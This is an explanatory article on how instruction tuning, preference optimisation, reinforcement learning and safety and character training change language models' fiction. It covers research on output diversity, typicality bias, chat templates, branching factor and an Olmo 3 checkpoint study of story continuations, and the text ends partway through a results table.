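# How Instruction Tuning and Safety and Values Training Change a Language Model's Creative Writing

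## What a base model is and what vendors add to it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer first trains it on a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. Few people use a base model directly. To make products such as ChatGPT and Claude, vendors give a base model further training, called post-training, so that it follows instructions, declines certain requests and keeps to a certain character. Very little post-training concerns stories or poems, yet every story a user requests from these products comes from a model it has altered. Researchers disagree about whether it makes the writing better, worse or merely more uniform, and the vendors of the best-known products publish neither their base models nor their training data.

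People often ask language models for fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found requests for fiction in 195,271 of 573,453 English-language ChatGPT conversations, or 34 per cent, using a broad definition that includes roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. A language model classified the conversations, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 by hand. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection that the Allen Institute for AI gathered between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published.

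These users are not a representative sample. The service needed no account and was hosted on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, so it probably drew technically minded people and perhaps also people who wanted to push the models towards explicit material. In addition, 2 per cent of the fiction users produced more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations. If only one conversation per user is counted, the share of fiction drops to 7.1 per cent.

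### How a base model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training document. To write, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same prompt can produce a different text each time.

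A setting called temperature controls how the model's scores are turned into probabilities, and raising it makes less likely tokens more probable. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose that after "She opened the" a model gives "door" 60 per cent, "letter" 30 and "piano" 10 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the figures become about 78, 20 and 2. At 2, "piano" rises to about 19 per cent. A second setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, the software draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens that together make up at least 95 per cent. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, tested their chat models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers published the data and the saved copies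 of the model (checkpoints) for every stage of training, which makes it a useful worked example for much of what follows.

A base model processes a request like any other text, by predicting the next token. Given a question, it produces whatever tends to follow such a question in its training documents, which may not be an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, and scraps that look like the contents of a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

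With fiction the difference can be stranger. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story prompts, one of them about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. As a continuation this is quite reasonable, since a line like that often sits in a list of writing exercises. Their post-trained model, InstructGPT, wrote about the frog. (Many developers now mix some instruction data into the last part of base training, so a newer base model may behave a little more like an assistant.)

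The next two passages are an illustration, not the record of an experiment. Both continue the same opening line: *The ferry stopped running in October, so my brother rowed us across.*

A base model might go on:

> He had never rowed anything. Our mother sat in the stern with the cat in a pillowcase and told him so, first in English and then in the language she kept for dentists. Halfway over he put down the oars and ate a sandwich. END OF SAMPLE. Paperback, 212 pp. Customers also viewed

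An assistant might go on:

> The oars dipped into the grey water, steady as a heartbeat. Neither of us spoke, and yet the silence felt like a language of its own. "We'll be all right," he said at last, and for the first time since the funeral, I believed him. Would you like me to continue, or to explore what happened before the crossing?

The base model continues a document, so its text includes the bookseller's page that comes next. The assistant completes a scene, resolves the feelings in it and then addresses the user. The base passage is also an unusually good sample. Other samples would repeat themselves or become incoherent by the second sentence.

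### From text predictor to assistant

The standard recipe for post-training comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the result to GPT-3's output 85 per cent of the time.

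The largest category of prompts in this data, at 45.6 per cent, was open-ended "generation", which includes stories along with much else. One of the sample prompts asks for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. But the researchers wanted answers that were helpful, honest and harmless. In the evaluation, contractors noted whether each answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant and whether it contained sexual or violent content, as many published novels do.

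**Instruction tuning**, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, is the first of these steps. It keeps the next-token objective and changes the documents: the model now trains on pairs of requests and answers, set out in a chat template, a fixed markup that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. The aim is a model that reliably answers. Contractors wrote the answers for InstructGPT, but for Olmo 3 other language models wrote most of them. This is what went into the instruction tuning of the smaller of the two Olmo 3 "Think" models, which reason at length before they answer:

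| Kind of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | 956,835 | 42% |
| Programming | 669,354 | 30% |
| Following precise instructions | 358,915 | 16% |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 4% |
| General chat | 89,854 | 4% |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4% |
| Other | 5,271 | under 1% |

There is no category for creative writing. Stories come in through general chat, where nearly all the prompts are from WildChat, the same collection in which Gupta and colleagues found so much fiction. Ettinger and colleagues took users' requests from WildChat, filtered them by topic, and had the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 write new answers. So at this stage, Olmo 3 Think learned most of what it knows about answering requests for stories from another model's stories. The Olmo 3 "Instruct" models, which answer directly, were trained on a larger share of such chat. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces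 their data table, lists 302,406 WildChat examples among about 2.1 million.

**Preference optimisation** trains a model on prompts paired with a better and a worse answer, to make answers of the better kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a reward model, as InstructGPT did. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style, which is one reason to expect it to affect a model's prose.

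Since 2022, vendors have increasingly used a model judge, a language model that scores or ranks answers, to decide which answers are better, and some skip the judging as well. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of Olmo 3 built 125,000 of their pairs by taking the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. When one of these prompts asked for a story, the larger model's story was automatically preferred, whether or not any reader would have liked it more. For another part of the data, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from the output of 23 models. The Instruct data also favoured concise answers, which is sensible for factual questions but doubtful for fiction.

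**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, trains a model to answer more problems correctly, using a program to check the answers instead of relying on opinion. In Olmo 3, the program compares a mathematical result with the known one, runs code against test cases, or confirms that an answer obeys every constraint in the prompt. There is no such test for a story. About a fifth of the prompts in this stage of Olmo 3 Think were general chat, however, and for those a model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. When Ettinger and colleagues ran the stage for longer on their 32-billion-parameter model, its score on a test of precise instruction-following rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Neither test measures fiction, but the results suggest that gains on checkable tasks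 may not extend to open-ended ones.

Many vendors, but not all, run these three stages in the order given here. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the sequences for several open models. Apertus 1.5, for example, went through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO, and a last alignment stage, in that order, and one version of Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning without any instruction tuning before it. The effect of DPO in different models may therefore be measured from quite different starting points.

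**Safety training** is meant to stop a model from producing harmful content. Olmo 3 includes safety data in its instruction and preference mixes instead of training on it in a separate stage. The data contains requests the model should decline, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that the model learns when to refuse and when to help.

**Values training** gives a model particular norms or a particular character. Anthropic does this with Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to judge answers, and OpenAI trains its models to follow a published document, the Model Spec. Neither has released the full procedure. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version in *Open Character Training*. For each of eleven personas, they wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model given this list wrote the preferred answers, the model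 in training wrote the rejected ones without it, and DPO trained the model to favor the preferred answers. The resulting model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which served as further training text. The method targets manner more than content. When someone asked where to buy steroids, every persona in their example declined to help, but the character training directly changed the prose of the refusals, and the "poetic" persona wrote about rivers that carve stone.

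The remaining vendor additions do not change the weights. A system prompt is text that the vendor places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. It can also produce a persona, though Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial prompts broke such a persona more easily than a trained one. Filters are separate programs that read the request or the answer and may block it. Fiction triggers them more often than most uses do. Two automatic detectors of toxic content were run on the conversations in WildChat, and by Gupta and colleagues' count they flagged 35 per cent of the fiction conversations and about 7 per cent of the others. When a story stops short, the user often cannot tell whether a filter, the system prompt or the training was responsible.

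### Diversity, originality and quality

People who say that post-training makes a model "less creative" may mean any of several things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

Output diversity for one prompt is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same request many times, such as a hundred requests for a story about a lighthouse. Output diversity across prompts is how much the answers differ when the requests differ. Stories on a hundred different subjects might still share the same heroine's name and the same consoling last line. Convergence, which some papers call mode collapse, is the tendency of answers to the same open request to resemble one another. Originality is how much a text differs from what other people have already written, and quality is how good a reader or judge finds a single text.

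A model can easily have one of diversity, originality and quality without the others. A model that recited a different published story each time would score well on diversity but have no originality. One that gave everybody the same strange and excellent story would have originality and quality without diversity. Raising the temperature makes the answers to one prompt more varied, but past some point it makes them incoherent. Instruction tuning can increase diversity across prompts while reducing it within a single prompt. A model that follows the request closely will write clearly different stories about a frog in Greece and a bear at the beach, but its tenth frog story may be nearly the same as its first. Some of a base model's variety is also useless. A simple comparison of texts would count GPT-3's list of writing exercises as diverse output, even though the user had asked for a story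 about a frog.

Mathematics gives a clear example of the trade-off between quality and variety. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different answers a model gave to each problem during reinforcement learning. The number fell below the base model's, even on problems the model had not yet solved, so the narrowing had spread from problems where it helped to problems where it did not. Fewer different answers is progress on a solved problem, but a request for a story has no single answer to narrow down to. For this reason, some training methods now treat quality and variety separately. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes one that keeps answers that are both highly rated and rare, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

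Quality also depends on what the reader wants. Gupta and colleagues object to studies that mark stories down for predictability after giving the model a short, generic prompt. The users in WildChat often wrote long, detailed prompts and wanted familiar genres, in which predictability may be part of the appeal. One user asked for the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations, with changes such as a different school, an added murderer, or an ordinary scarf made magical. Most of the variety in those stories came from the user, so a model with little originality of its own may have been good enough.

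## Why training aimed at other goals can change stories

Preference optimisation has the clearest theory of any part of post-training. Its objective has an exact solution, so one can derive how a weak preference in the reward would change the stories a model writes. But the theory does not cover instruction tuning or explain why training on one kind of request should change the answers to another.

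### The objective and its solution

RLHF and DPO share an objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out when they introduced DPO. Training looks for the model π that maximises

> average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is a score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The reference model, π₀, is a copy of the model from before this stage, usually the instruction-tuned model rather than the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the reference. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, even when moving further would increase the reward.

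The solution is

> π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new distribution π′ gives each answer its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by *Z*(*x*), a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. For any model π, the objective equals β log *Z*(*x*) − β × KL(π ‖ π′). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π′ and positive otherwise, so only π′ maximizes the objective. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman says language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

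When the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt are compared, *Z*(*x*) cancels, so the new ratio is the old ratio times exp(difference in reward/β). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that modest differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At a β of 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the ratio by about 150. If the rewards are equal, the ratio does not change, so the answers that were more likely under the reference model remain more likely.

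Researchers explain the loss of variety differently. Rafailov and colleagues present the KL term as a safeguard that keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL term can counteract but not remove. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the whole objective, because its exact solution is already narrow when β is small, and a better training algorithm would only get closer to that solution. All three positions are consistent with the formula. For fiction, a lot depends on whether equally good stories get equal rewards.

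### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do not, because raters favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. As a stand-in for familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use the log probability that the reference model gives an answer:

> reward = true quality + α × log π₀(y | x)

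The weight α is the strength of the bias. Put this reward into the solution, and exp(α log π₀/β) becomes π₀ to the power α/β. Together with the π₀ already there, that gives

> π′(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so the new model's probabilities for them are the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled. This is similar to lowering the temperature, except that the change applies to whole answers and is part of the weights.

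Suppose a model knows four equally good ways to open a story, and α is twice β, so the power is 3.

| Opening | Reference probability | Cubed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| A letter | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| A funeral | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| A recipe | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over the options, falls from 1.28 to 0.89 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is equivalent to going from 3.6 equally likely openings to 2.4. The share of stories that open with the recipe falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, although the recipe is as good an opening as the storm.

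Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. People tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The fitted α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

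In four other datasets, raters preferred the more probable answer about 54 to 62 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not match those answers for correctness, so the more probable answers may also have been better. The rater in one of these datasets was also GPT-4 rather than a person. None of the five datasets was built to measure taste in fiction.

The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.003 on the total. At a β of 0.1, the power would then be about 1.03, far below 3. A typicality bias of the measured size may therefore explain only a little of the narrowing in long stories, unless β is very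 small or raters of fiction prefer typical text much more strongly than raters of general answers do.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that better reward models would not remove the bias, because a model that predicted raters' judgments perfectly would also reproduce their taste for the familiar. The paper also found that collapse is not inevitable, since with some models and datasets the answers varied more than the human texts they were supposed to match.

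### How a mild preference removes dark endings

The formula applies to any feature that raters reward or penalise. Suppose half of the reference model's stories have dark endings, and a dark ending lowers the reward by 2β, other things being equal. Training then multiplies the weight of each story with a dark ending by exp(−2), or about 0.135. The new share of stories with dark endings is 0.5 × 0.135 / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5), or about 12 per cent.

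A penalty of 2β can reflect a mild dislike. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference in reward. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, and raters would choose the brighter of two otherwise equal stories 55 per cent of the time. Training turns this 55–45 split among raters into an 88–12 split in the model's stories.

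The penalty's effect also depends on the prompt. If someone asks for a tragedy and the reference model would end it darkly 90 per cent of the time, the same penalty reduces that to 55 per cent. If the reference model would end the story darkly only 10 per cent of the time, the penalty reduces that to 1.5 per cent. It therefore removes most of the dark endings that nobody asked for, which are the ones most likely to surprise a reader.

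### How a penalty could reach fiction

In the formula, each prompt has its own rewards and its own *Z*(*x*). A penalty on answers to a request for bomb-making instructions changes nothing in the answers to a request for a war story. If safety training does affect the war story, the cause lies in how neural networks generalise from one prompt to another, and the formula has no term for that. (No such transfer is necessary if raters also prefer pleasant writing when they judge stories.)

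Training aimed at other goals may change stories through the reward model. In RLHF, a single reward model scores the answers to every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues write that developers usually build it by taking the instruction-tuned model and adding a layer that outputs one number. The reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. If most of the violence in that data came from answers that raters marked down, the reward model may well give a low score to violence in a war story too. DPO also adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, so it could have the same effect.

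Training can also change stories through the assistant's persona. A base model has to infer from the text so far what kind of author is writing. Post-training gives it many examples of one author, a polite and careful helper, and it may then write stories as that helper would. A model that Maiya and colleagues trained to have a "poetic" persona put rivers and stone into a refusal about steroids, which shows that a trained manner can carry over to very different requests. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated page on the writer Gwern's website, claims that tuned models refuse to write unrhymed poems or steer them towards rhyme, though it reports no experiment. A penalty on harmful content would not explain this habit, since rhyme is hardly a safety matter, but a learned pattern for how an assistant's poem sounds might.

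These two routes should change stories in different ways. A shared reward model should mainly reduce content that raters penalised, such as cruelty or despair, while a persona should also change the style of harmless stories.

### The effect of answer format

A third route is the chat template, which appears in every tuning example and may come to trigger a certain kind of answer. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested this by giving the same tuned models the same instructions with and without the template. For each of several tasks, they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored diversity as the average distance between answers to the same prompt. A higher score means more varied answers. The table gives the scores on two sets of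 story prompts, WritingPrompts and ROCStories.

| Model | WritingPrompts: template | WritingPrompts: plain | ROCStories: template | ROCStories: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

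Every model tested wrote more varied stories without the chat template. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only modestly, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept it down. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. Asking for creativity inside the template barely made stories more varied. On a smaller Llama model, the WritingPrompts diversity score rose from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the plain prompt.

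Removing the template probably adds some of this extra variety by making the model act as if it were untuned. Yun and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how well it followed precise instructions. It scored 0.31 with the template and 0.16 with a plain prompt, slightly below the untuned base model's 0.18. A reward model also gave higher scores to the answers written with the template. A model that went back to continuing documents instead of following instructions would still get a high diversity score.

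Yun and colleagues also tuned a copy of the model on plain instructions and prompted it without a template. They conclude that it was as diverse as the template-tuned model given a plain prompt. Their scores were close on WritingPrompts, at 0.53 and 0.55. On ROCStories, however, the copy scored 0.40, which is closer to the template-tuned model's score with its template (0.36) than without it (0.47). So the markup itself may matter less than whether the prompt looks like those used in tuning.

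### Instruction tuning copies its examples

Instruction tuning has no reward, so it changes stories for a different reason. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a text is about from how it answers the request. Developers want instruction tuning to change how a model answers, but next-token training teaches the model to imitate both. If the stories in the tuning data reuse a few names and settings, the model learns those along with the format. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions that researchers traced a recurring lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

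Consistent with this account, models that predicted the tuning data more accurately wrote less varied stories, and more tuning examples reduced variety further. Springer and colleagues then tried to block the copying. They trained a model from scratch on documents that began with short labels for topic, action and the people involved. During instruction tuning, they left the model's choice of labels alone and trained only the text that followed. The finished model wrote its own labels, then a story to match them. At 2.5 billion parameters, this closed roughly 85 per cent of the gap in story diversity between the ordinary tuned model and the base model. This is good evidence that much of the lost variety was in subject matter. However, only developers who control the base training can use the method.

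### Measuring the narrowing: the branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many ways forward a model has as it writes. Their measure, the branching factor, is

> branching factor = exp(H / N)

where *H* is the entropy of the model's whole output for a prompt and *N* is the length in tokens. A model that chose evenly among five tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 5. The researchers estimated it from 50 samples per prompt, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, for base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their tasks included story writing.

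The tuned models' branching factor was two to five times lower overall. The difference was greatest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor fell in some cases from about 12 plausible next tokens to about 1.2. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or prompt detail did. Because so few plausible tokens remain, changing the temperature or top-p has little effect.

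The tuned models received their prompts in the chat template, so some of the measured difference may come from the template. The branching factor also measures variety in wording, not in ideas. Even at 1.2 choices per token, a 100-token passage has the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely versions, and all of them could express the same ideas. Tuning also doesn't cause all of the narrowing. Base models become more predictable as their own text accumulates, and when Yang and colleagues replaced that text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again.

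On the story task, the branching factor fell more during instruction tuning, a stage that the reward formula does not describe, than during later training in two of three cases. In one open set of checkpoints, instruction tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO (a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF) then lowered it to 2.17. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, instruction tuning reduced it by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for instruction tuning.

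### Does tuning only select a style?

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge and abilities from base training, and post-training mostly teaches it which familiar format to use when responding to users. Yang and colleagues adopt a version of this view in which tuning steers the model towards certain opening words, and those words lead into predictable text that the base model could already write.

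To test this, they had the base Llama 3 70B write answers, but a smaller tuned model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, supplied a single word wherever the base model was uncertain. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. Apparently, a few words in the assistant's style were enough to make the base model write more like an assistant. The prompts were general questions and exam questions, not requests for stories. Because the small model supplied words where the base model was least certain, the procedure itself may account for part of the drop.

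Selection and typicality bias are easy to confuse because both favour text that the base model could have written. Typicality bias should lead the tuned model to write the story that is most probable under the base model for that prompt, whereas selection may lead it to settle into a style that the base model would rarely have used there. Yang and colleagues found that the base model gave the assistant-like openings a low probability, which is evidence for selection, at least for the first few words. Experiments on base models' own stories test this more directly.

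In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), Samanta, Holtzman and West found selection in a much simpler setting. When they asked for a random digit or a die roll in 100 different wordings, the base model's preferences varied with the wording. After instruction tuning, all the wordings produced answers close to a pattern that one wording had already produced in the base model, and later training mostly sharpened that pattern. For more open tasks, such as inventing a colour name, the researchers could not identify the original pattern in the base model, so it remains a conjecture that the same thing happens with stories.

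If tuning makes some kinds of stories more likely without erasing the model's ability to write others, a different request should bring back some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues asked a tuned model several times for a story beginning "He was still in the building." The three examples they print are all detective stories, and two of them feature a Detective Miller. They then asked for five answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. The new stories included one about a writer alone in a library during a storm and another about an old man wandering through his own memories. Across poems, stories and jokes, this kind of prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, and it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity without changing the weights.

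## The same model compared before and after each training stage

Researchers have theoretical reasons to expect narrower stories after tuning, but they have to measure how much narrower the stories become and at which stage. The cleanest way is to give the same task to checkpoints of one model from successive stages. Comparing ChatGPT with another developer's base model would mix the effect of post-training with differences in architecture, size and training documents. Checkpoints of a single model share all three, so any difference between their stories must come from the added training or from how researchers prompted them.

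Researchers usually give the base model plain text and the tuned model a request in its chat template, so differences in the writing may come from the prompt as well as the training. Each stage also starts from the model produced by the previous one, so the same DPO training might have a larger or smaller effect on a different starting model.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, compared instruction-tuned models with versions that had also gone through RLHF. It tested them on summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions, not on fiction, and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 inputs. RLHF made the models better at handling unfamiliar inputs, but it substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same input. Variety across different inputs also fell, though by less. Because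 the baseline models were already instruction-tuned, the study could not show how instruction tuning itself affected variety.

### Four checkpoints and three kinds of fiction

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison for fiction. It covers the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and three checkpoints of the Instruct model built on it, taken after instruction tuning, after DPO and after RLVR. Each checkpoint continued stories that people had begun.

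The stories came from three sources. *The New Yorker* supplied 3,023, all under 5,000 words and published between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me a Story, a collection by 28 recruited writers who answered set prompts in workshops and revised their drafts after feedback. The last 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish a story without review. Li and colleagues cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its sentences and sampled five continuations from each checkpoint at each cut. They compared these continuations with the author's own ending.

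The base model received only the story so far. The tuned checkpoints received it in the chat template, with instructions to finish the story in the same tone, style and narrative voice.

Li and colleagues measured three properties of the continuations. The first is how unevenly a story moves from one subject to another. They represented the meaning of each sentence numerically and measured the distance, or jump, from each sentence to the next. Then

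> thematic unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps / average jump

If the jumps in a passage alternated between 1.0 and 1.2, the average would be 1.1, the standard deviation 0.1 and the unevenness about 0.09. A story scores higher if it stays with one subject for several sentences and then leaves it abruptly, and it scores zero if all its jumps are the same size, however large.

The second property is emotion. A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 labels, which Li and colleagues grouped into families. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, while "surprise and curiosity" also includes confusion and realisation. Sentences without a marked emotion count as neutral. When tested on 1,000 sentences using four broad groups, the classifier chose the correct group 66 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues argue that its errors affect human and model text alike, so they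 would make the differences between the two kinds of text look smaller than they are.

The third property is style, which they measured with a program trained to represent how a sentence is written and ignore what it is about. One measure is the variance in style from story to story, as a multiple of the human variance. The other is the distance between the model's style and the human authors', which is near zero when the two sets of sentences are alike.

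### What each stage changed

These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Measure | Human | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic unevenness | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral narration | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
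| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Fear and anxiety | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Variance in style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

By the end of post-training, the continuations were 22 per cent less uneven than the human endings. The final model's average jump was slightly larger than the human one (1.167 against 1.133), but its jumps were more similar in size. Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each continuation 200 times and remeasured the unevenness. Human endings were 0.023 more uneven in their original order than when shuffled. For the final model the difference was only 0.005, so sentence order contributed little to its continuations' unevenness.

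In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a story about snorkelling, the human author describes floating peacefully, then a bell calls everyone to lunch and the narrator looks back on the trip. The tuned model continues the same story with a shadow moving along the sand and builds suspense steadily from there. The human ending scores 0.42 and the model's 0.11. They chose this pair because the gap was large, and a typical pair would differ much less.

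Anger and surprise fell well below the human level, but sadness and fear ended slightly above it. This does not fit the simple explanation that raters prefer cheerful text and training removes whatever is unpleasant. The main things missing from the tuned model's stories were characters getting angry with one another or finding something out. The figures count sentences, however, so they cannot show whether the stories ended happily.

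Nobody read the stories for this study, and Li and colleagues make no claim about their quality, so it is unclear whether a reader would find the more even rhythm flat. Measures closer to the experience of reading, such as how well a model can predict what happens next, may be a better guide.

### How far to trust the base model's excess

The base model also differed from the human authors. Its stories had more than twice the human share of conflict, while the tuned model's had too little, and its style varied six times as much from story to story. Li and colleagues suggest that emotionally charged genres are over-represented in the web text it was trained on. On this account, post-training overcorrects the base model's excess.

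Part of the base model's excess over the human level is probably an artefact. Its conflict score was far above that level only for *The New Yorker*. For the workshop stories it was 12.2 per cent, against 11.2 per cent for the human authors, and for StoryStar it was 9.7 against 9.9. The excess in surprise and curiosity is more reliable because it appeared in all three collections, including the workshop stories, at 32.7 per cent against 15.2, and StoryStar, at 23.7 against 13.3.

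The base model's *New Yorker* continuations also had unusually long sentences. They averaged about 500 words in only 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 words per sentence in the human endings. Li and colleagues sampled at a high temperature of 1.2, and some of these continuations may have run on or become incoherent. A classifier required to label such a sentence might well choose an emotion that no reader would find there.

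The short continuations also affect the measurement of style. Li and colleagues represent a story's style by the average over its sentences, which is noisier when there are few of them. When they based every story's average on eight sentences, the base model's variance fell from 6.0 times the human level to 2.5 times. The tuned checkpoints stayed below the human level, at 0.44 times after instruction tuning and 0.29 times at the end of training.

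The prompt mattered even more. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction as the tuned models, written as plain text without the chat template. On a matched set of *New Yorker* stories, this reduced its variance in style from 3.0 times the human level to 0.70 times, without any training. Instruction tuning then lowered the variance to 0.52 and DPO to 0.34, so training did narrow the style, but from a starting point much closer to the human level than the sixfold figure. In the two other collections, the base model's variance never exceeded the human level by more than a trivial amount, with or without the instruction.

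Thematic unevenness comes out of the same control much better. With the instruction, the base model nearly matched the human authors in all three collections, and the final model was clearly lower:

| Stories | Human | Base with instruction | After instruction tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
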